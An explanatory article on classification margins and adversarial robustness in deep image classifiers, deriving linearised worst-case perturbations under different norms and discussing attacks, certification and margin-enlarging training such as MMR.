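# Linearised worst-case perturbations for enlarging classification margins in deep networks

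## What is a classification margin, and why is it hard to compute for a deep network?

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a class, such as "cat" or "truck". Deep neural networks, which compute their answer through many successive layers, do this very accurately on ordinary pictures. Yet many of them change their answer when the pixels change by too little for a person to notice. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, give the example of a panda photograph that a network classifies as a bucket after such a change. The margin of a picture is the size of the smallest change that alters the network's decision, so a network with large margins keeps its decision under any small change. For most deep networks, nobody can compute the margin exactly. Methods for enlarging it therefore use estimates, and the estimate that needs the least computation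 comes from replacing the network with a linear function near the picture.

Margins in ordinary networks are very small. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, searched for the smallest perturbation that changed a network's decision on each of 100 test images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They compared an ordinary network with one of the same design trained on deliberately perturbed images, a method called adversarial training. The table gives each network's accuracy under perturbations up to a given Euclidean length.

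| Length of perturbation | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.25% | 90.83% |
| 0.1 | 51.43% | 86.29% |
| 0.25 | 1.91% | 79.93% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 65.4% |

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. A perturbation of length 0.25, spread evenly over all of them, changes each by about 0.0045, roughly one step on the 256-step scale that image files use for brightness. A perturbation of this length is enough to make the ordinary network misclassify nearly every image.

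### Scores, boundaries and distances

For an input x the network computes one score per class, f_1(x) to f_K(x). These scores are the logits, and the predicted class is the one with the highest logit. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest scores are equal. If x belongs to class y and the network classifies it correctly, its margin (or input margin) is the length of the shortest perturbation δ that carries it to the boundary:

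margin(x) = min ||δ||_p  subject to  f_y(x + δ) = max over j ≠ y of f_j(x + δ)

Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, split this problem up by pairs of classes: for each wrong class i they ask how far x must move before f_i ties with f_y. The smallest of these pairwise distances is the margin. (If a third class overtook the true class on the way to the tie, the boundary with that third class would be closer still.)

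The subscript p specifies the norm, the rule for measuring the size of a perturbation. The l_1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all the pixel values, the l_2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the l_infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any single value. Changing one value in a CIFAR-10 image from 0 to 1 gives a perturbation of size 1 in all three norms. Changing every value by 8/255, a common limit in robustness tests, gives an l_infinity size of only 0.031, but an l_2 size of about 1.7 and an l_1 size of about 96. A network can have large margins in one norm and small ones in another.

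The input margin is often confused with the logit margin, which is the true class's score minus the highest other score. *Does simple trump complex?* (Brooks, Davel and Mouton, 2025) defines both. The logit margin is positive when the network is right and zero on the decision boundary. Computing it takes a single evaluation of the network, but it is not a distance between inputs.

A network can have a larger logit margin than another but a smaller input margin. For example, let the input be a single number, x = 0.6, and let there be two classes. The true class's logit exceeds the other's by 100(x − 0.5) in network A and by 2x in network B. Network A therefore has a logit margin of 10, which the softmax function converts into a probability of 99.995% for the true class. Network B has a logit margin of 1.2 and a probability of about 77%. But A's decision changes at x = 0.5, only 0.1 away, while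 B's changes at x = 0, which is 0.6 away. A's input margin is one sixth of B's, despite its far more confident output, because its logits change fifty times as fast relative to each other.

### The linear case

Dividing the score by its rate of change gives the distance exactly when the classifier is linear. Let a two-class classifier decide by the sign of f(x) = w·x + b, where w is a vector of weights and b a constant. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. Among all perturbations of a given Euclidean length, the one pointing along w (or directly against it) changes the score most, by ||w|| per unit of length. The shortest route to a score of zero therefore runs along w, and its length is

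margin(x) = |w·x + b| / ||w||

If w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 1), the score is 9 + 4 − 5 = 8 and ||w|| is 5, so the margin is 8/5 = 1.6. The perturbation of this length that reaches the decision boundary is (−0.96, −1.28). It moves x to (2.04, −0.28), where the score is zero.

The support vector machine, the classic large-margin method, uses this formula to find the linear classifier whose smallest margin over the training set is as large as possible. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number changes no decision or margin, so the method can fix their scale by requiring every training point to have a score of at least 1 on the correct side. The closest points then have a score of exactly 1 and a margin of 1/||w||, so minimising ||w|| maximises the smallest margin, as Guo and Zhang (2021) explain in *Recent Advances in Large Margin Learning*. The objective and constraints are convex,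 so a solver can find the best solution without getting stuck at an inferior one.

### Why a deep network has no such formula

The rate at which a deep network's scores change depends on the input, unlike in the linear case, where w is the same everywhere. The direction that looks like the shortest route to the boundary at x may therefore stop being the shortest a little further on. The boundary can bend towards x in some directions and away from it in others, and the constraint in the definition of the margin is no longer convex.

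Networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs) illustrate the difficulty. A ReLU outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. While no unit switches on or off, the network is a linear function, so the input space divides into polytopes with a separate linear function on each. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) uses this to obtain the exact margin for some inputs. It compares the distance from x to the decision hyperplane of the linear function on x's polytope with the distance from x to the edge of that polytope. If the hyperplane is at least as near as the edge, its distance is the margin. If the edge is nearer, the closest decision change may lie in another polytope, and there can be enormously many of these because n units have up to 2^n on-off patterns.

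*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) proves that deciding whether a ReLU classifier changes its decision within a given l_infinity distance is NP-complete, and extends the result to other l_p norms. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can decide this for every network in time polynomial in the network's size. Approximating the margin is also hard, at least in the l_1 norm. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proves under the same assumption that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor of roughly ln n for a network of n neurons. For 10,000 neurons that factor is about 9. The difficulty comes from the nonlinearity. For purely linear networks such questions are linear programs, which are solvable in polynomial time, and *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*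 (2026) concludes that the activation function determines how hard they become.

These are worst-case results. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, tested whether they depend on exact coincidences among the weights by adding a little random noise to every weight. Under a standard assumption about randomised algorithms, no exact method then runs in expected polynomial time for every starting network, even with a single hidden layer. The theorem does not establish how hard typical trained networks are to verify. In practice, exact methods have had trouble scaling. Weng and colleagues reported that Reluplex, an exact verifier from 2017, could need a few hours for one data point on a network with 5 inputs and 300 hidden neurons. Verifiers have improved since then, but their performance still varies greatly between benchmarks.

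### Why ordinary training does not help much

Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true class. This loss depends on the logits and has no term for distance in the input space. Once a training image has a large logit margin, its loss is close to zero and it has little further influence on the weights, even if it lies very near the boundary. Network A above would therefore have a loss close to zero.

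Gradient descent may still enlarge margins as a side effect, as it does for linear networks on separable data. Guo and Zhang point out that the convergence is extremely slow, with an error that shrinks like 1/log t after t steps. Halving the error requires squaring the number of steps, for instance from a thousand to a million.

For nonlinear networks, the bias of gradient descent may not even favour a larger distance between inputs and the decision boundary. Theorists have shown that gradient descent drives certain networks towards a maximum-margin solution, and *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) extends such results to a broad set of architectures. But the margin in these theorems is a logit margin relative to the size of the weights, not a distance between inputs. Vardi (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, identifies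 settings in which this bias leads two-layer ReLU networks to solutions that small perturbations defeat, although robust networks that fit the same data exist. Where the bias does favour the most robust boundary, *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) gives cases in which gradient descent takes impractically long to reach it.

### Attacks as a test of robustness

Because the margin is too hard to compute, researchers mostly test networks by attacking them. Clean accuracy is a network's accuracy on unperturbed test inputs. Robust accuracy is its accuracy after a named attack has perturbed those inputs by at most a stated size ε.

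The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) adopted in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. It tries to raise the loss L as far as possible without leaving the allowed region around the original input. In the l_infinity norm each step is

x_new = Π( x + α · sign(∇L) )

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and α is the step size. Taking the sign moves every pixel value by the same amount in whichever direction raises the loss. The projection Π then moves any value more than ε from its original back to that limit. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly. This suggested that PGD was finding about the highest loss that a gradient method could, though they acknowledged that isolated, much higher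 maxima might exist.

Croce and Hein (2020) showed in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that PGD can fail badly for more mundane reasons, such as its fixed step size. Their replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with large steps. Whenever progress stalls, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. APGD-CE is the version that maximises cross-entropy.

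The other weakness is the cross-entropy loss. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 1,000 changes no decisions or margins, but it pushes the probability of the true class so close to 1 that the computed gradient rounds to zero, leaving the attack with no direction to follow. This is one form of gradient masking, in which gradient-based attacks fail although small decision-changing perturbations exist. In Croce and Hein's tests, one CIFAR-10 network kept 89.48% accuracy under APGD-CE but had 0% under their full set of attacks.

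That full set is AutoAttack. It combines APGD-CE with three other attacks:

- a targeted APGD, which pushes the input towards one chosen wrong class after another, using a loss that rescaling the logits does not affect;
- a targeted version of the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the network's scores but no gradients.

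An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Brooks and colleagues give a typical result for ordinary training. A VGG-16 network with 89.24% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 had 0% robust accuracy under APGD-CE alone, with perturbations of l_infinity size 8/255.

### Bounds from above and below

A successful attack finds a perturbation that changes the decision, so the margin is at most the size of that perturbation. It may well be smaller, since a better search might find a nearer point. The distances of Paiton and colleagues are upper bounds of this kind. A failed attack proves nothing about the margin, so robust accuracy measured under an attack is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. This holds for AutoAttack too. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust networks, lists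 each entry's AutoAttack accuracy beside its best known accuracy.

Certification gives a lower bound on the margin by proving that no perturbation up to some size r changes the decision. Weng and colleagues do this by using two straight lines to bound each ReLU that could be either active or inactive within distance r. Carrying these bounds through the layers gives a range that contains every score the network can produce within that distance, and usually some it cannot. If the true class scores highest throughout the range, the margin is at least r. Otherwise, the network may still be robust at r, because the scores that favour another class may be ones it cannot produce. On small networks, these certified distances were within a factor of two to three of the exact margin, and computing them was more than 10,000 times faster than running Reluplex.

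*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) distinguishes complete verifiers, which decide every case but need a lot of computation in the worst case, from incomplete ones, which use a relaxation that needs less computation but sometimes cannot decide. Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks*, obtain lower bounds from the linear polytopes instead.

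When both kinds of bound are available, they can confine a network's robust accuracy to a narrow range. Croce and Hein tested a network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, that had been trained with certification in mind. At an l_infinity perturbation size of 0.3, its certified accuracy was 93.32% and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy lies within that interval of 0.64 percentage points.

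## How does linearising a network give its worst-case perturbation in closed form?

For a linear classifier, the margin is the score divided by the length of the weight vector. A deep network has no single weight vector of this kind, but close to a given input x it behaves approximately like a linear classifier. The first-order Taylor approximation of the score for class i is

f_i(x + δ) ≈ f_i(x) + ∇f_i(x)·δ

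Backpropagation computes the gradient ∇f_i(x), which lists the rates at which the score changes as each pixel value increases. Linearising the network means treating the linear approximation as exact. For a ReLU network, it is exact as long as x + δ stays in the same polytope as x. Further away it may be poor, but treating it as exact gives a formula for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision.

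### The boundary becomes a hyperplane

Take the true class y and one rival class j. Let g = f_y(x) − f_j(x) be the difference between their scores, and let a = ∇f_y(x) − ∇f_j(x) be the gradient of that difference. If the network classifies x correctly, g is positive. After linearisation, a perturbation δ changes the score difference from g to g + a·δ, so the two classes tie when

a·δ = −g

This is a single linear equation in the pixel changes, so its solutions form a hyperplane, whereas the original condition, f_y(x + δ) = f_j(x + δ), describes a surface that may curve in any way. The minimal-norm problem therefore becomes finding the point on a known hyperplane closest to x.

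For example, a network might correctly classify a two-pixel image as a cat, with a cat score 2 higher than the dog score. If the gradient of this difference is (3, −4), brightening the first pixel by a small amount t raises the difference by 3t, while brightening the second by t lowers it by 4t. Under the linearisation, changing the pixels by δ_1 and δ_2 makes the two scores equal when 3δ_1 − 4δ_2 = −2.

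### The dual norm gives the distance

The distance depends on how much a perturbation of size 1 can lower the score difference. The dual norm of a is defined as exactly this amount:

||a||_* = max a·v  subject to  ||v||_p ≤ 1

Reversing the best v turns the largest increase into an equally large decrease. Since a·δ grows in proportion to δ, a perturbation of size t can lower the difference by at most t||a||_*. Lowering it by g therefore takes a size of at least g/||a||_*. The reversed v, scaled to this size, lowers the difference by exactly g, so this size is enough.

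Hölder's inequality identifies the dual norm. For any two vectors,

|a·δ| ≤ ||a||_q ||δ||_p  where  1/p + 1/q = 1

and for every a some nonzero δ makes the two sides equal. The dual of l_p is therefore l_q. The distance from x to the hyperplane, which is the linearised margin against class j, is

|f_y(x) − f_j(x)| / ||∇f_y(x) − ∇f_j(x)||_q

The l_2 norm is its own dual, while l_1 and l_infinity are duals of each other. In the example, the gradient (3, −4) has an l_2 norm of 5, an l_1 norm of 7 and an l_infinity norm of 4. Dividing the score difference of 2 by the dual norm of the gradient gives a margin of 2/5 = 0.4 in l_2, 2/7 ≈ 0.286 in l_infinity and 2/4 = 0.5 in l_1.

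Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015) derived this formula for neural networks, under any norm, in *Learning with Adversary*, later retitled *Learning with a Strong Adversary*. Elsayed and colleagues derived it independently in 2018 and credit the 2015 paper with the earlier derivation.

Unlike the logit margin, the linearised margin does not depend on the scale of the logits, because multiplying all logits by 1,000 multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by 1,000. For the one-pixel networks of the previous section, the formula gives 10/100 = 0.1 for A and 1.2/2 = 0.6 for B. These are the exact input margins because both networks are linear.

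This holds only if the linearisation applies to the logits. Huang and colleagues linearised the softmax probabilities instead, which can give a very different distance. With two classes and a logit difference of g, the difference in probability is tanh(g/2). Dividing this by the dual norm of its gradient gives sinh(g)/||a||_q rather than g/||a||_q. For the cat image, treated as a two-class problem, the l_2 estimate becomes 3.63/5 ≈ 0.73 instead of 0.4. At a logit difference of 10, the estimate from the probabilities would be about 1,100 times the estimate from the logits, because probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1 and their slope at a confidently classified input is tiny. The direction of the perturbation does not change in the two-class case, so linearising the probabilities still works there when only the direction is needed.

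### The perturbation in each norm

The minimising perturbation also has a closed form. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, published in the same month as the paper by Huang and colleagues, give it for a general l_p norm. In the notation used here it is

δ = −g · sign(a) · |a|^(q−1) / ||a||_q^q

where the sign, absolute value and power apply to each pixel separately. Taking the product with a confirms the result: each pixel contributes −g|a_i|^q / ||a||_q^q, and these contributions add up to −g. The case p = 1 needs a limit, because q is then infinite. The table gives the three common cases, where k is the pixel with the largest gradient and e_k is a change of 1 in that pixel alone.

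| Norm | Smallest perturbation | Two-pixel example | Change in score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_2 | −g · a / \|\|a\|\|_2^2 | (−0.24, 0.32) | −0.72 − 1.28 = −2 |
| l_infinity | −g · sign(a) / \|\|a\|\|_1 | (−2/7, 2/7) | −6/7 − 8/7 = −2 |
| l_1 | −g · sign(a_k) · e_k / \|\|a\|\|_infinity | (0, 0.5) | 0 − 2 = −2 |

In the l_2 norm, the worst-case perturbation changes every pixel in proportion to its gradient. The second pixel has 4/3 times the influence of the first, so it changes 4/3 times as much. On a real image, this produces a faint pattern that is strongest where the network is most sensitive.

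In the l_infinity norm, only the largest change to any pixel counts. Once one pixel has moved by 2/7, moving the others by 2/7 adds nothing to the size, so all of them move by that amount. The gradient determines only whether each pixel becomes brighter or darker. (A pixel with zero gradient has no effect on the linearised score, and the formula leaves it alone.)

A unit of change adds the same amount to the l_1 norm at every pixel, so the worst-case perturbation puts all the change in the pixel where it has the most effect. In the example, the second pixel brightens by 0.5 and the first doesn't change. If several pixels tie for the largest gradient, the change can be divided among them in any way with the same effect.

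In the two-pixel case, the solutions differ so much because perturbations of a fixed size form a different shape around x under each norm: a circle for l_2, a square for l_infinity, and a diamond with its corners on the axes for l_1. As each shape grows, the point where it first touches the line 3δ_1 − 4δ_2 = −2 is the solution for that norm. The square touches the line at a corner, where both pixels have changed by the full amount, and the diamond at a corner where only one pixel has changed. The circle touches it at the foot of the perpendicular from x. Intermediate norms give intermediate solutions. For p = 1.5, the perturbation is about (−0.20, 0.35), which favours the second pixel more than the l_2 solution does.

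Each perturbation is the smallest only in its own norm:

| Perturbation | l_1 size | l_2 size | l_infinity size |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (−0.24, 0.32) | 0.56 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| (−2/7, 2/7) | 0.571 | 0.404 | 0.286 |

The choice of norm affects the margin much more with thousands of input values than with two. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image has a score difference of 5, and each of its 3,072 gradient entries has magnitude 0.1. Its linearised margin is then 5/307.2 ≈ 0.016 in l_infinity, or about four steps on the 256-step brightness scale. The margin is about 0.90 in l_2 and 50 in l_1.

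The formula also doesn't include the requirement that pixel values stay between 0 and 1. No single pixel can change by 50, although here changing 100 pixels by 0.5 each would do equally well because their gradients tie. Without a tie, the limit would make the true l_1 distance larger than the formula's. For example, if the second pixel of the cat image starts at 0.8, it can brighten by only 0.2, which lowers the score difference by 0.8. Removing the remaining 1.2 requires darkening the first pixel by 0.4, so the total change is 0.6 instead of 0.5.

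A perturbation of exactly the computed size produces a tie, so an attack has to go slightly further. DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli et al.) multiplies its final perturbation by 1.02 to cross the boundary. It also repeats the linearisation at each new point until the decision changes, whereas the formula above is a single step.

### Many rival classes

A network with K classes has K − 1 rivals to the true class, and each rival contributes a hyperplane. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe the result geometrically. After linearisation, the inputs that the network assigns to class y fill a convex polyhedron, whose flat faces lie on these hyperplanes. Since x is inside, the shortest way out leads to the nearest hyperplane. A path to the nearest hyperplane cannot cross another one first, because the other one would then be nearer. The linearised margin of x is therefore the smallest of the pairwise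 distances:

min over j ≠ y of ( f_y(x) − f_j(x) ) / ||∇f_y(x) − ∇f_j(x)||_q

Huang and colleagues prove the same result algebraically. They point out that the perturbation computed for a particular rival class may not make the network choose that class, because a third class may score higher than both it and the true class. Taking the smallest perturbation across all rival classes avoids this problem if the aim is only to change the decision.

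The class with the nearest decision boundary does not always have the second-highest score. Suppose the network in the example also has a truck class, whose score is 3 below the cat score, and that the gradient of the cat–truck difference is (0, 8). This gradient has a norm of 8 in l_1, l_2 and l_infinity, so the truck boundary is 3/8 = 0.375 away in all three. The dog boundary is farther away in l_2 and l_1, at 0.4 and 0.5, although the dog score is higher than the truck score. In l_infinity the dog boundary is closer, at 0.286. The nearest class therefore also depends on the norm used to measure the perturbation.

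Finding the minimum requires a gradient for each of the K classes. Huang and colleagues estimate that this takes K times as much computation as finding the gradient of the loss, which is a single number and so needs only one gradient. The extra computation matters a great deal with a thousand classes, though little with ten.

### Linear classifiers and the support vector machine

If the network is linear, with scores w_1·x + b_1 and w_2·x + b_2, the score difference is w·x + b, where w = w_1 − w_2 and b = b_1 − b_2. Its gradient is w at every input, so linearising it introduces no error. In the l_2 norm, the formula reduces to the exact linear margin from the previous section, and Elsayed and colleagues show that maximising its smallest value over the training set yields the support vector machine. In other norms, the smallest margin is 1/||w||_q when the weights are scaled as in the support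 vector machine. For l_infinity perturbations, q = 1, so a larger margin requires a smaller sum of absolute weights.

The general-norm distance formula was applied to linear classifiers long before it was used in deep learning. Mangasarian (1997), in *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane*, used a closed form for projecting a point onto a plane to find the plane with the smallest total distance to the points it misclassifies. Audet, Hansen and colleagues (2004), in *Exact Solution of L∞-norm and L2-norm Plane Separation*, note that the formula was already known in other settings, and that Mangasarian appears to have been the first to use it explicitly for separating classes.

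These distances can be computed, but optimising them can be hard. Mangasarian's problem has a convex objective, but w must have a dual norm of exactly 1, and the set of such vectors is not convex. With l_1 distances the dual norm is l_infinity, so the set is the surface of an n-dimensional cube. The cube has 2n flat faces, and solving one linear program per face gives the best plane. For every other l_p norm, Mangasarian shows that a related decision problem is NP-complete. This difficulty arises when no plane separates the data perfectly, even though the classifier is linear.

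### Fixing the size of the perturbation

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, had linearised networks a year before Huang and colleagues, but for the fixed-budget problem. Here the size limit ε is given, and the aim is to find the perturbation within it that raises the loss L most. The first-order approximation of the loss is

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ∇L(x)·δ

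By the definition of the dual norm, the largest increase in this approximation is ε||∇L||_q. In the l_infinity norm, each pixel can change by up to ε independently of the others. It adds most to the loss by moving the full distance in the direction of its gradient's sign, which gives

δ = ε · sign(∇L(x))

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs one gradient computation, regardless of the number of classes. Each step of PGD, described in the previous section, applies the same formula with a step size α in place of ε.

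Goodfellow and colleagues began with a linear score w·x. Ordinary image files discard differences smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a sensible classifier should not react when every pixel changes by less than that. Yet the perturbation ε · sign(w) raises the score by ε||w||_1. If the n weights have average magnitude m, this increase equals εmn, so it grows in proportion to the number of pixels even though the perturbation's l_infinity size stays at ε.

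In the CIFAR-10 example above, a change of 1/255 in every pixel can lower the score difference by 307.2/255 ≈ 1.2. If the signs were random, most of the contributions would cancel and the typical change would be about 0.02. Consistent with this, Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on random noise did little to protect a network against FGSM.

They tested the method on several networks:

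| Classifier | Dataset | ε | Error rate under FGSM | Average confidence in those errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier without hidden layers | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 (preprocessed) | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

A maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions, so maxout networks, like ReLU networks, are piecewise linear. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of such a simple attack as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. A later test counts against a literal reading of this explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that inputs and their FGSM versions lie in different linear regions of the network, and that the network is more nonlinear in the FGSM direction than in a random one. FGSM can still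 succeed because the gradient only has to point in a damaging direction, even if the loss does not rise by the amount the linearisation predicts.

The corresponding solutions for other norms follow from the dual norm in the same way. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, give a single formula for them:

δ = ε · sign(∇L) · ( |∇L| / ||∇L||_q )^(1/(p−1))

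For p = 2, the worst-case perturbation is the gradient rescaled to length ε. As p approaches 1, the perturbation concentrates on the pixel with the largest gradient magnitude. As p goes to infinity, the exponent falls to zero and the formula reduces to FGSM.

### How the two problems are related

The minimal-norm problem is to find the smallest perturbation that changes the score difference by a given amount, and the fixed-budget problem is to find the perturbation of a given size that changes it the most. If both use the same linearised function, their solutions point in the same direction and differ only in length.

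When the perturbation targets the score difference g instead of the loss, a budget of ε can reduce g by at most ε||a||_q. The decision can therefore change only if ε is at least g/||a||_q, the linearised margin. For the cat image and the dog class, an l_infinity budget of 0.1 gives the perturbation (−0.1, 0.1), which lowers the score difference from 2 to 1.3. The difference reaches zero at a budget of 2/7.

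For logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes, the equivalence extends to the loss without approximation. If the label y is +1 or −1, the loss is log(1 + exp(−s)), where s = y(w·x + b). The loss rises as s falls, so the perturbation that lowers s most also raises the loss most. FGSM is therefore exact here, as Goodfellow and colleagues observe, and it changes a correct decision whenever ε exceeds the l_infinity margin. They trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%, so nearly all the test digits had margins below 0.25.

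The fixed-budget problem can be hard even for a linear model. Lyu and colleagues consider linear regression with a matrix of weights, where the loss is the length of the error vector. Finding the worst perturbation then means maximising a convex function, which is hard in general. Logistic regression avoids this difficulty because its loss depends on a single linear score.

With more than two classes, the loss and the nearest boundary can call for different directions. If p_j is the probability that the network assigns to class j, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

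∇L = − Σ over j ≠ y of p_j ( ∇f_y − ∇f_j )

The loss gradient combines the directions towards all the rival boundaries, with more weight on the more probable rivals. In the cat, dog and truck example, dog has a probability of about 0.114 and truck about 0.042, which gives a loss gradient of roughly (−0.343, 0.121). Along this direction, the linearised network's decision changes from cat to dog after an l_2 distance of 0.48. The truck boundary is only 0.375 away, but the loss gradient points more towards the dog boundary because dog is more probable.

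Huang and colleagues compared the two approaches on MNIST, using perturbations with an l_2 length of 1.5. The table shows the remaining accuracy, so lower figures mean a more effective attack. "Nearest boundary" is the minimal-norm direction, computed from the linearised probabilities and scaled to the same length.

| Network | Unperturbed | Sign of loss gradient | Loss gradient | Nearest boundary |
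|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | 98.0% | 19.3% | 9.1% | 7.8% |
| Two hidden layers, trained with dropout | 98.2% | 25.6% | 13.5% | 23.8% |
| LeNet (convolutional) | 99.2% | 69.4% | 40.0% | 37.9% |

The nearest-boundary direction was slightly more damaging in two of the three networks. The loss gradient was clearly more damaging in the network trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Both directions are optimal only for a linearised function, so neither is certain to do more damage on the real network. The sign perturbation did poorly partly because Huang and colleagues compared perturbations of equal l_2 length. It is the best linearised attack on the loss for a given l_infinity size, but for a given l_2 length the best is the loss gradient.

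## How close is the linear estimate to the true margin?

The linearised margin is a score difference divided by the fastest rate at which a perturbation can reduce it. This rate is calculated from the gradient at x, so the estimate is exact if the gradient stays constant between x and the decision boundary. Otherwise, the estimate can be too large or too small, and moving x in the direction it gives may never reach the boundary.

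### The second-order error

Take the cat image from the previous section, whose cat score is 2 higher than its dog score. Move it in the direction of its l_2 worst-case perturbation, and let g(t) be the score difference after a distance t. At first the difference falls by 5 per unit of distance, because its gradient has an l_2 norm of 5. Adding the next term of the Taylor expansion gives

g(t) = 2 − 5t + (k/2)t²

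where k is the second derivative of the score difference along this line. (Some training methods penalise curvature of this kind.) The linearisation drops the last term and predicts a tie at 2/5 = 0.4, whatever the value of k. If there are no higher-order terms, the tie really occurs here:

| k | True crossing | Linear estimate of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.306 | 31% too large |
| 0 | 0.4 | exact |
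| 5 | 0.553 | 28% too small |
| 8 | none on this line | no distance to compare |

With a negative k, the score difference falls increasingly fast, so the boundary is closer than the linear estimate. With a positive k, the fall slows down. At k = 8, the difference stops falling at t = 0.625, where the cat score is still 0.44 ahead, and then rises again. For any k above 6.25, the difference also starts rising before reaching zero. The network may still have a boundary with the dog class in another direction.

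The error depends on the margin as well as on k. Let m be the linearised margin and s the initial rate of fall, here 5. When the correction is small, the true crossing is at roughly m(1 + km/(2s)), so the relative error grows in proportion to m. If the cat score were only 0.2 ahead, with k = −10 as before, the estimate would be 0.04 and the true crossing 0.0385, reducing the overestimate from 31% to about 4%.

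*Neural Expansion* (2026) makes the formula exact by keeping the remainder, R, the part the linearisation leaves out. In the notation used here, the distance to the boundary along the line is (g(0) + R)/s. For k = −10, R is −0.469, and (2 − 0.469)/5 gives the correct 0.306. The exact formula accounts for the error but can't be used to correct it in advance, because R has to be evaluated at the boundary point the formula is meant to find.

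The example so far has followed a single line, but if the boundary bends, its nearest point may lie off that line, and the margin is then smaller than the distance along the line. This error is separate from the error in estimating the distance along the line, because a perfectly flat boundary at a distance of 0.306 would still give an estimate of 0.4 if the score difference fell as it does for k = −10. Paiton and colleagues measured the curvature of decision boundaries near 50 CIFAR-10 test images. At every boundary point they examined, the boundary bent towards the input in some directions and away from it in others. Adversarial training made the boundaries flatter.

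### Where the formula is exact

In a ReLU network, the second derivative is zero inside each polytope, and the slope changes only at the edges, where it jumps. Suppose the cat image's score difference starts at 2 and falls at a rate of 5, so the linear estimate of the distance to the decision boundary is 0.4. If a unit switches on at t = 0.2, where the difference is 1, and the slope steepens to 10, the true distance is 0.3. If the slope flattens to 2 instead, the true distance is 0.7. If the unit doesn't switch on until t = 0.5, the difference reaches zero before then and the estimate is correct.

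The linearised margin, d_D, is certain to equal the true margin if it is no larger than d_B, the distance from x to the edge of the polytope. Within the polytope, the input to each hidden unit is a linear function of the pixels, and the unit switches where that function is zero. The distance from x to that hyperplane is again the function's absolute value at x divided by the dual norm of its gradient, and d_B is the smallest such distance over all hidden units. If d_B is smaller than d_D, d_B is still a lower bound on the true margin, because the network is linear up to that distance and its decision does not change.

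*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* turns both distances into a penalty for training, the Maximum Margin Regularizer (MMR):

MMR(x) = max(0, 1 − d_B/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d_D/γ_D)

The first term pushes the edges of the polytope until they are at least γ_B away from the training image. The second does the same for the linearised boundary, up to a distance of γ_D. For a misclassified image, d_D counts as negative, so the penalty is even larger. Training minimises the cross-entropy plus a multiple of this penalty. To speed up learning, the method starts by averaging each term over several of the nearest hyperplanes and gradually reduces their number.

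The table gives the share of test images for which the formula provably yields the exact l_2 margin.

| Network | Dataset | Ordinary training | With MMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | MNIST | 0.02% | 0.20% |
| One hidden layer | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.37% | 11.22% |
| One hidden layer | German traffic signs | 1.12% | 99.97% |
| Ten hidden layers | German traffic signs | 0.14% | 94.86% |
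| Convolutional | Fashion-MNIST | 0.00% | 0.09% |
| Convolutional | German traffic signs | 0.00% | 0.00% |

On traffic signs, MMR made the formula exact almost everywhere for the fully connected networks but made almost no difference for the convolutional ones. The estimate can still be nearly right where it cannot be proved exact, because the slope may change only slightly at the edge of a linear region.

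Enlarging the polytopes also makes networks easier to certify. On MNIST, with l_infinity perturbations of up to 0.1, a convolutional network trained with MMR and adversarial training had a robust error of exactly 3.6%. For the ordinary network, the same tools could only show that the robust error was between 74% and 100%. On CIFAR-10, the benefit was smaller and the loss of accuracy on unperturbed images was larger. At a perturbation size of 2/255, MMR alone reduced the robust error from at least 91% to between 57.5% and 61%, but raised the error on unperturbed images from 24.6% to 34.6%.

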